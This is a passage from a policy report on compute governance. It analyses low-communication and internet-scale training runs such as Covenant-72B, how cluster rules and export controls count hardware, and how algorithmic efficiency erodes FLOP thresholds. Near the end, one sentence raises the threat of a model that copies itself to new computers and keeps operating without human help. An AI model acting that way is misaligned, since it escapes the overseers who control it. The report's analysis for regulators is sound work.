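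The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the sites needed links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s and that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

Developers have good reasons to use low-communication training even if no rule applies to them. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of computing time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best conventional method. Regulators therefore can't treat low-communication training as a sign of evasion.

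The main technical drawback is that learning becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6. Getting the same result from eight sites as from one would therefore cost about 1.5 times as much, before any extra spending on staff and networks. The results for Decoupled DiLoCo suggest that a well-tuned system may lose less efficiency than this at eight groups, but nobody has tested thousands.

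### Traffic for one model size

The table covers 30 training steps for a model with 72.7 billion parameters, whose full set of 16-bit gradients is 145 GB. It assumes that each site has a 1 Gbit/s link and calculates for 40 seconds per step, or 20 minutes in total, and that the chips wait while the site sends its data.

| Method | Data each site sends | Sending time | Share of time spent calculating |
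|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4,360 GB | 9.7 hours | 3% |
| One exchange every 30 steps | 145 GB | 19 minutes | 51% |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 36 GB | 5 minutes | 81% |
| The same, sending 1 value in 64 | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 99% |

If the chips keep working while the data travels, the 4-bit method needs a link of only about 0.24 Gbit/s. The last row uses the compression from Covenant-72B, a 2026 training run over the public internet. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sends the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saves the rest to add to later updates.

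The table leaves out downloads. In Covenant-72B, every site downloads every other site's update. With 20 sites, each downloads 38 GB a round, which takes five minutes at 1 Gbit/s. With 1,000 sites, each would download 2 TB a round, which would take more than four hours, so a much larger network would need some other way to combine the updates.

### Linked large data centres

The largest developers can already train across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model in multiple data centres, although it is unclear how many or how far apart. A company that owns its sites can connect them with dedicated fibre, which can carry the roughly 300 Gbit/s between sites that ordinary training of a 100-billion-parameter model needed in Douillard and colleagues' simulation. Low-communication methods make such a run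 cheaper and more reliable, but it can be done without them.

The usual reason to spread a training run across many sites is to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, each site would hold roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough for any sensible threshold to cover it on its own.

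Splitting a training run across countries creates a problem of jurisdiction. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organization RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) consider distributed training as a way for Europe to combine chips now scattered across many countries. Each government could inspect the hardware on its own territory, but none could verify the whole run without the others' cooperation.

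### Small professional sites

Covenant-72B is the largest training run over the public internet found so far. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run trained a model with about 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain, and a validator checked whether each contribution improved the model. An average of 17 sites contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

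The batch sizes and round times imply that training took about 80 days. At the same rate, the network would need more than four and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Covenant-72B performed well for the amount of computation used to train it. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 80.6 against 84.3. These results are evidence that the training method works at this scale, but because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, they do not show that training over the internet can compete with frontier laboratories.

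Each site needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, so these were not hobbyists' machines. One reason for the requirement is that every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. The parameters and the optimizer's records take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 870 GB in total. Eight B200s have about 1,500 GB of memory, whereas eight H100s have 640 GB. Software can move some of this data to ordinary memory, as the Covenant team did, but a site still needs a lot of memory close to its processors.

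The network connections were probably professional too. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication per 20 minutes of calculation, with limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. If each limit covered a whole site, the site would take about 145 seconds to send its 2 GB and ten minutes to download the other sites' updates. The figures fit much better if the limits applied to each of a site's eight chips, which would give the site about 4 Gbit/s for downloads.

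Even so, training over the internet improved quickly. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run, trained a 10-billion-parameter model and spent about 82% of its time calculating. Covenant-72B reached about 94% with a model seven times as large.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread because much of the work is generating answers. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Most of them ran a slightly outdated copy of the model and returned text for scoring, so they didn't have to exchange gradients. The machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

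Chip export controls still work against this kind of network, because each site needs advanced chips. Kryś and her co-authors likewise conclude that export controls remain relevant. Rules based on site size are much weaker, since each site can be small.

### Home computers and botnets

The best real test of home hardware is Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The organizers also ran a few of the machines. Each machine holds only some of the model's layers, so the machines must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. A compression method cuts that traffic about a hundredfold. The training error stayed close to that of a centralized run.

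The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Each contributor averaged 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or about 2% of an H100's full speed. At that rate, the same network would need more than 40 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The contributors had also chosen to run the software on suitable machines.

A botnet would have worse hardware and less reliable access to it. Suppose criminals control a million devices, and one in ten has a usable graphics card with 8 GB of memory and a training speed of 10^13 FLOP/s. In theory, the 100,000 cards could perform 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. Limited memory, slow uploads and unreliable machines would make it take far longer in practice.

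Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including gradients, so one card can hold half a billion parameters. A model with 72.7 billion parameters would need a chain of about 145 cards, each holding a different part of the model and passing its results to the next.

In a model of this size, each card passes on 8,192 numbers for every token and later sends the same amount back in the other direction. At 16 bits per number, a 60 Mbit/s upload can handle about 230 tokens a second, while the card could process about 3,300, so the card would sit idle 93% of the time. Compression like that in Pluralis-8B could remove this bottleneck, but only if it works as well for a much larger model on much worse machines.

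A chain also stops when any of its machines drops out. If home computers stay available for three hours on average, a chain of 145 loses one about every 74 seconds. Spare machines can take over, but they need an up-to-date copy of the missing part, sent over the same slow links.

The table combines these limits. The second and third factors are assumptions, and the fourth extends Epoch AI's estimate to about 140 chains working in parallel.

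| Cumulative limit | Speed divided by | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 cards at full training speed | 1 | 116 days |
| One card in five available at any time | 5 | 1.6 years |
| Half the work lost to interruptions | 2 | 3 years |
| Less efficient learning across many chains | 2.6 | 8 years |
| Slow uploads, without compression | 15 | 120 years |

Each assumption could be wrong by a factor of a few, but the training run would still take years or decades. Meanwhile, owners would replace their machines or remove the malware, and each new generation of chips would make the work cheaper elsewhere. Renting enough H100s for a run of this size cost about $7 million in 2024. A botnet is therefore a poor substitute even for someone who pays nothing for hardware or electricity, and regulators have little reason to design training rules around it.

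### How far internet training could grow

Willing contributors could support much larger training runs. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. In December 2025, the largest internet runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

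Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long and uses two comparisons to estimate how far it could go. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That figure is optimistic for training because protein simulations, unlike training, divide into jobs that machines can run independently. The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, although Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train models. Epoch AI estimates from these cases that internet runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

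Decentralized training runs don't need to reach the frontier to cross a fixed legal threshold, however. A run 21 times as large as Covenant-72B would cross 10^25 FLOP, and that increase is within even Epoch AI's lower estimate. If growth continued at 20-fold a year, a run would reach that size around spring 2027. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take a 208-fold increase, which is well above the lower estimate but far below the higher one.

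### How rules define a cluster

A rule on clusters has to state how much computing power it covers and which machines count together. Three American or international texts differ widely on these points. The table converts their thresholds to H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at full speed.

| Rule | Threshold | Machines counted together | H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations/s | One data centre, with links above 100 Gbit/s | About 100,000 | 1.2 days |
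| November 2026 export rule | 12,000,000 TPP | One data centre or several "linked data centers" | About 760 | 154 days |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster of AI chips | 16 | 7,300 days (20 years) |

Real training runs often reach about 40% of full speed, which would make each of these times two and a half times as long.

The executive order required companies to report very large clusters. Its threshold counted operations without adjusting for bit length, so a company that used the H100's 8-bit speed would have reached it with about 50,000 chips. The definition was weak because it covered only machines in the same data centre with fast links between them. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, counted at their 16-bit speed, would have fallen outside it even if they were training one model. The condition on link speed made sense in October 2023, a month before the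 DiLoCo paper appeared. Decoupled DiLoCo has since trained a model over links 20 to 50 times slower than 100 Gbit/s.

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that owners of clusters above a threshold of 16 H100s would have to register them with a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, which would monitor their use. One cluster below the threshold can't do much, since even 16 H100s at full speed would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run. The treaty's limits on research could also slow the development of better ways to link small clusters. The drawback of such a low threshold is that the rule would cover many universities and ordinary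 businesses, since 16 H100s fit in two servers.

Covenant-72B is a useful test of all three rules. A site with eight B200s has a TPP of about 288,000, or 18 H100-equivalents, so each site would have been just above the treaty's threshold. Twenty such sites have a combined TPP of 5.8 million, which is less than half the November 2026 threshold, and about 0.4% of the executive order's capacity threshold. Neither American rule would therefore have covered the network, even if it had counted as one cluster.

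*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that splitting hardware can weaken rules based on cluster size and recommends thresholds for memory as well as computing speed.

### "Linked data centers" in the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 export rule is the only one of the three in force, and it directly covers hardware at several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are "linked" if a network lets them operate as one facility, pooling their hardware, spreading work among themselves and keeping copies of the same data. A digital connection is enough, and the summary of the definition gives no minimum link speed or maximum distance. That makes it more robust than the executive order's definition, because developers can't avoid it by using low-communication methods to train over slower links.

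It is less clear whether the definition covers every low-communication run. Sites that train one model share a task and regularly synchronize their copies of the model, which fits the purpose of the rule. But each site works alone most of the time, on its own data, and may have no system for moving work to another site. The wording fits a cloud company that manages several buildings as one service better than it fits independent companies connected only by a customer's training software. Regulators could reduce the doubt by also counting the total computing power that one customer uses to train one model across all sites.

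The definition could also be too broad, because cloud companies routinely link data centres for backup and to handle peaks in demand, even when no customer trains a model across them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese and other restricted customers. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key subjects for comments to the agency. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

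The threshold applies only to capacity that serves these restricted customers. An American company could link a million chips in Norway for its own use without triggering this part of the rule. For restricted customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can train a language model, so applying the exemption requires knowing what the customer runs.

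The rule also applies if, after the export, a data centre that used its chips for a permitted purpose starts to supply a restricted customer above the threshold. It covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. Data centres that were already supplying such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

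The rule depends entirely on what the exporter knows. An exporter can ask one cloud company about its customers and its other buildings, but will find it much harder to learn that a customer also rents chips from companies in other countries and uses them all for the same model. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the agency has narrowed its old position on remote access but, judging by the rule's text, has not fully abandoned it. The legal control still applies to the chips and their export, not to their rental.

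### Training thresholds across many sites

Spreading a training run across sites doesn't lower the total compute that the EU, California and New York count, but it makes enforcement harder. Kryś and her co-authors warn that distributed training could help developers divide their compute to stay below thresholds, spread advanced capabilities to more people, and make training runs harder to detect and shut down. If a run takes place in one building, a government can inspect the building's power supply or order the operator to stop, but a network like Covenant's can lose several sites and replace them within a few rounds.

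Regulators could still target the developer. The company behind Covenant-72B published the model under its own name. If a similar run exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the company offered the model in Europe, it would be the natural party to hold responsible, even though it didn't own most of the chips. A project with no clear organizer would be harder to regulate, especially if anyone could download the finished model.

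Splitting a training run across sites can push a model over a compute threshold that it would otherwise have stayed below. Epoch AI estimates that a model needing 8 × 10^24 FLOP at one site would need about 1.2 × 10^25 across eight, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

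## How algorithmic progress moves a fixed FLOP line

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to train a given model, although splitting the training run across sites slightly increases it. Estimates of this reduction range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed legal line of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP each year, even if every developer reports honestly. If the yearly gain is tenfold, a developer can match last year's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP.

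### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer obtains per FLOP. Researchers measure an improvement by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same test score with a quarter of the training compute, its gain is 4. Effective compute combines this gain with the physical total:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

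A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because the old method would have needed that many operations to match it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the growth of effective compute from three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, developers spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Legal FLOP thresholds reflect the first two trends but not the gains in algorithmic efficiency.

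Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include the effect of better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to make these estimates. Researchers can choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through the points. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, release date and performance across many models. Both methods need figures for training compute, which companies often keep secret, and a test that stays informative for years.

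### The historical baseline

Most later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used the statistical method on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted standard English texts. Their starting point was a scaling law in which one part of the loss shrinks as the model grows and another as the data grows:

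loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then allowed each parameter and each token to count for more every year. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up:

1 ÷ (halving time for compute) = 1 ÷ (doubling time for N) + 1 ÷ (doubling time for D)

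If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 13 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given performance to halve was also 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

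The estimate covers only pre-training and cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. It also implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset. They warned that their work did not provide compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

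The statistical model also treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can bias the result in either direction. If the firms with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, and so understates progress. But the regression finds a weaker effect of data than experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, which suggests that it overstates progress. Whitfill's rough correction makes estimated progress about nine times slower. Applied to the growth rate, it would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%.

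### Why later estimates differ

The highest figures come from work on how little compute developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied models released from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. The median of these lines was a 16-fold gain a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57-fold.

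These figures are noisy because a few models determine each line. At one score level, the calculated gain was about 30,000-fold a year. The line there begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. When a critic objected that such models were driving the result, Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model. The weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

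A comparison of two models from the same company makes a high rate of algorithmic progress more believable. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall about 40-fold a year. The newer model reasoned at length before answering, which could explain some of its advantage, but the base versions of the two models also had very similar scores.

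Another 2025 estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues, tried to exclude models that had learned from stronger ones. The paper combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability. According to Epoch AI, its main method gave a 6-fold gain a year, and two alternatives gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Scher criticizes the main method because it derives the link between compute and capability from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Scher also sees no reason to exclude distilled models, since a developer trying to catch up will use whatever stronger models exist. Including them is right for a regulator who wants to know when others can reach a given capability, but it would be wrong for predicting how far the leaders can go, because they have no stronger model to copy.

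Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used at most 10^19 FLOP per run and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs and training methods alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains did not multiply, so together they cut compute by only about a factor of 15, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and found a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year.

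Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, help explain how a low and a high estimate can both be right. They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effects of compute, methods shared across the industry, each company's own techniques, and differences between individual models. Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of their data, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the least compute any major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, or about 6-fold a year. Including smaller developers, it fell about 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. These two annual rates are counted from January 2023, by which time a model had reached that score, to the end of the data. The average developer's efficiency improved at a rate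 close to the historical baseline, while the efficiency of the best small model available at each date rose far faster.

The table compares the main estimates.

| Source | Gain per year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Public data and methods in small controlled runs, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | Pre-training, including better data, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | Methods shared across the industry, 2022–2025 |
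| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (alternatives 10 and 20) | Mostly pre-training, with distilled models excluded from the main method |
| Scher | 16 (median) to 57 (weighted) | Least compute to match an earlier model, including data, distillation and post-training |

Epoch AI's best guess is that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. There is too little public data on post-training to measure its contribution directly. New model designs alone can't explain such a high figure. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek's V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text that stronger models had written.

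Agreement between published rates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes three estimates of 3-fold to 4-fold a year: the 2024 baseline, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of running finished models. These are separate quantities, so one does little to confirm another.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

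Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with old and new methods. The largest change they examined was the move from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

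The gap widens because the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old algorithm and C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The new algorithm matches the old one with C ÷ f(C) operations, where

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 60% of b, each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.5 times as large.

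Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023. They estimate that at that scale, the move to an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. All the methods they considered cut it by a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For the smallest runs, the total reduction was less than 100-fold, even after they added published estimates for better data and other methods they had not tested.

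The direction of this finding is more certain than its exact size. The transformers in the experiment had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The statistical method also gives a very different result for the same change: Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought about a sevenfold gain.

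If gains do depend on scale, compute controls are more robust than the yearly rates suggest. A developer restricted to small training runs would get only part of the benefit of new methods. Researchers might not recognize the best methods, because one that works well at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

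However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term shortage of compute could lead developers to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress favoured large runs when developers could keep making them larger. A strict cap would change that incentive, so past progress is a poor guide to how long the cap would stay effective.

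Scale also complicates writing effective compute into law. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw operations, but much harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "mixture of experts" design, which many recent transformers use and which activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of ever larger models of this kind grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Regulators would have to name a reference algorithm, and their choice could decide which models the law covers.

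### Prices are a separate measure

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model on the test questions, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training compute, such as cheaper chips, companies serving more users at once, and competition reducing profit margins.

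*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier study that tried to separate these causes, attributing about 1.3-fold a year to cheaper hardware and 3-fold to better algorithms. The study based the algorithm figure on models with downloadable weights, because several companies can offer the same model and competition keeps prices close to costs.

Treating the 13-fold yearly fall in price as the rate of training efficiency gains would give the wrong date for when a capability drops below a compute threshold. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model with a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in 11 months, but at 3-fold a year it would take about two years. The falling price matters more for risks that depend on running a model many times or for a long time.

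### How quickly the line erodes

Suppose efficiency rises r-fold a year. After t years, a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 ÷ r^t. Setting this equal to 10^25 gives

t = 1 ÷ log10(r)

The table applies the same calculation to smaller amounts of compute. The third row is what 16 H100s could do in a year at full speed, and the last is what one RTX 5090 gaming card could do.

| Compute now sufficient for a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
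|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU line) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's limit) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP (16 H100s for a year) | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (one gaming card for a year) | 8.1 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

The first row is more reliable than the last. It requires a 10-fold reduction, and Mertens and colleagues observed larger reductions within about two years. The last row requires a reduction of more than 7,000-fold, at a scale where many of the best methods may work less well. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, the first would take about five years and the last about twenty. The gaming card's limited memory is a separate obstacle.

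The rate of progress may also change. The data gains that Patel and Han measured came largely from better selection of existing web text, and developers can select from the same stock only so many times. But AI systems could automate the work of choosing and testing data, which would speed it up and make the waiting times shorter than the table suggests.

A FLOP line is also imprecise at any one date. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. That gap equals more than three years of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year. Two models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same month can therefore differ far more in capability than two models on opposite sides of the line.

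Algorithmic progress also weakens limits on chips and sites, though their legal definitions stay accurate. About 760 H100s, the capacity at which the November 2026 export rule begins to apply, could perform 10^25 FLOP in five months. After one year of tenfold algorithmic progress, that would be enough to reproduce a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. At threefold progress a year, reaching that point would take about two years.

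### Following the frontier or guarding a fixed level

Whether this erosion defeats compute controls depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. Some researchers think governments should focus on the developers with the most compute, who will usually be the first to create new capabilities. Others think certain capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to have without supervision, even after the leading developers have moved far beyond them.

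Pilz, Heim and Brown developed the reasoning behind the first view in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given capability (the "access effect"), and everyone can get more from a fixed budget (the "performance effect"). The leaders benefit from the same improvements and have more compute to apply them to, so they can stay ahead. Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply similar reasoning in *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which proposes a system of secure processors that would check how AI chips are used. They accept that malicious actors could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute, but think this would not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models, which are likely to be the main source of international security risks.

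Barnett argues for the second view. A training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and every model below the threshold is safe. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Governments can respond at first by lowering the threshold, but developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, Barnett writes, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

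The evidence suggests that leading developers benefit from efficiency gains at least as much as others do. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large developers gain more, because many improvements work best at large scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A rule that follows the frontier can therefore still identify most of the models with the newest capabilities. This is compatible with Barnett's argument, which concerns what everyone else can do later.

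The same arithmetic gives the length of the delay. Suppose a leader trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while another developer can afford only 10^25. The smaller developer's budget stays the same, but each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation as the year before. It would reach the leader's original capability after 2.6 years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, 1.4 years at 10-fold, and 10 months at 60-fold. In the slowest case, the leader's effective compute would meanwhile have grown more than 1,000-fold, so the smaller developer would have the original capability but be much further behind the leader.

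The first view relies on governments and companies using this delay well. If the leader discovers that its model can find serious flaws in software, it can warn the software's maintainers and help fix the flaws before others have a similar model. A longer delay lets them fix more. Pilz, Heim and Brown do not assume that this will happen by itself, and they advise governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, by building defences or by slowing the spread of the worst capabilities. Their position is therefore closer to Barnett's than a simple contrast suggests.

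The two views differ more sharply on whether small amounts of compute can safely remain outside the system. Aarne and Petrie's exemption is reasonable while 16 H100s can produce only a weak model. If efficiency keeps rising, the same hardware will eventually produce a model that governments once considered dangerous. Aarne and Petrie recognize that stockpiles of unregistered chips matter for enforcing global rules on AI development, and that most practical policies need some assurance of worldwide compliance. Their confidence about small amounts of compute therefore applies to controlling the leading models, not to keeping a particular capability from spreading.

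A single failure would also do much more harm under the second view. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors for training but only a few to run. The largest models with downloadable weights take up about a terabyte, which is small enough for anyone to copy, and no known method can prove to another government that a developer has deleted every copy. The first view allows a dangerous model to exist as long as a supervised company protects it, but under the second, governments would have to stop the first training run, because controlling the finished model would mean monitoring far smaller clusters.

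Barnett is right that if efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate, the compute needed for any given capability will eventually fall below any fixed threshold. It is uncertain whether progress will continue until small clusters are enough, because some capabilities may need a minimum amount of computation, and nobody knows what that minimum is. The argument matters to governments even if training on a gaming card never becomes possible, since a 10- to 100-fold fall in the compute required would make the thresholds now in law ineffective.

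### Which risks fit each view

Raising the threshold as the frontier advances suits risks that depend on one party being ahead of another. An AI system gives a military advantage only if the rival lacks an equally good one, so a government that wants to preserve its lead can tolerate wide access to older models. This approach also suits dangers that nobody has identified yet, because they are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, where safety tests and incident reports can reveal them.

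The fixed-level view suits harms that a better model elsewhere does not prevent. Help with biological weapons is the clearest case, because a model that can guide a novice through the necessary steps remains just as useful to that person after leading developers release something more capable. Epoch AI notes that, if progress is fast enough, novices could have the compute to train such a model themselves soon after frontier models first reach that level.

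Barnett would add models that can automate AI research, or could be modified to do so. Such a model could find further efficiency gains just by running, which would reduce the training compute its successors need. A rule that covers only the largest training runs might then miss the models that are making it obsolete. The same concern applies to a model that can copy itself to new computers and keep operating without human help.

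Cyberattacks fall between the two. A defender with a better model can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them, which favours a threshold that follows the frontier. But hospitals and small companies often install fixes late, so an older model can remain dangerous to them long after the leading laboratories have built better ones.

The level of danger can also change, because society can become harder to harm. Heim and Koessler include the number and abilities of malicious actors, and the strength of emergency-response institutions, among the reasons to move a threshold. If suppliers screened orders for dangerous biological materials more reliably, a model with the same knowledge would do less damage. Such defenses could offset some of the fall in training cost, but only for threats that someone has anticipated.

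Supervising the leading developers requires raising the threshold as training runs grow, while covering a fixed capability requires lowering it as algorithms improve. Ansari cites a proposal that fits the first aim, which would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because frontier training runs have grown so much. If that threshold then followed 5-fold yearly growth at the frontier, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If it instead followed a fixed capability while efficiency rose 3-fold a year, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^25, a factor of 225 lower. The higher threshold would suit the reporting duties in California and New York, which aim at the leading developers, while a treaty that bans dangerous training would need the lower one.

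## Compute that the training total leaves out

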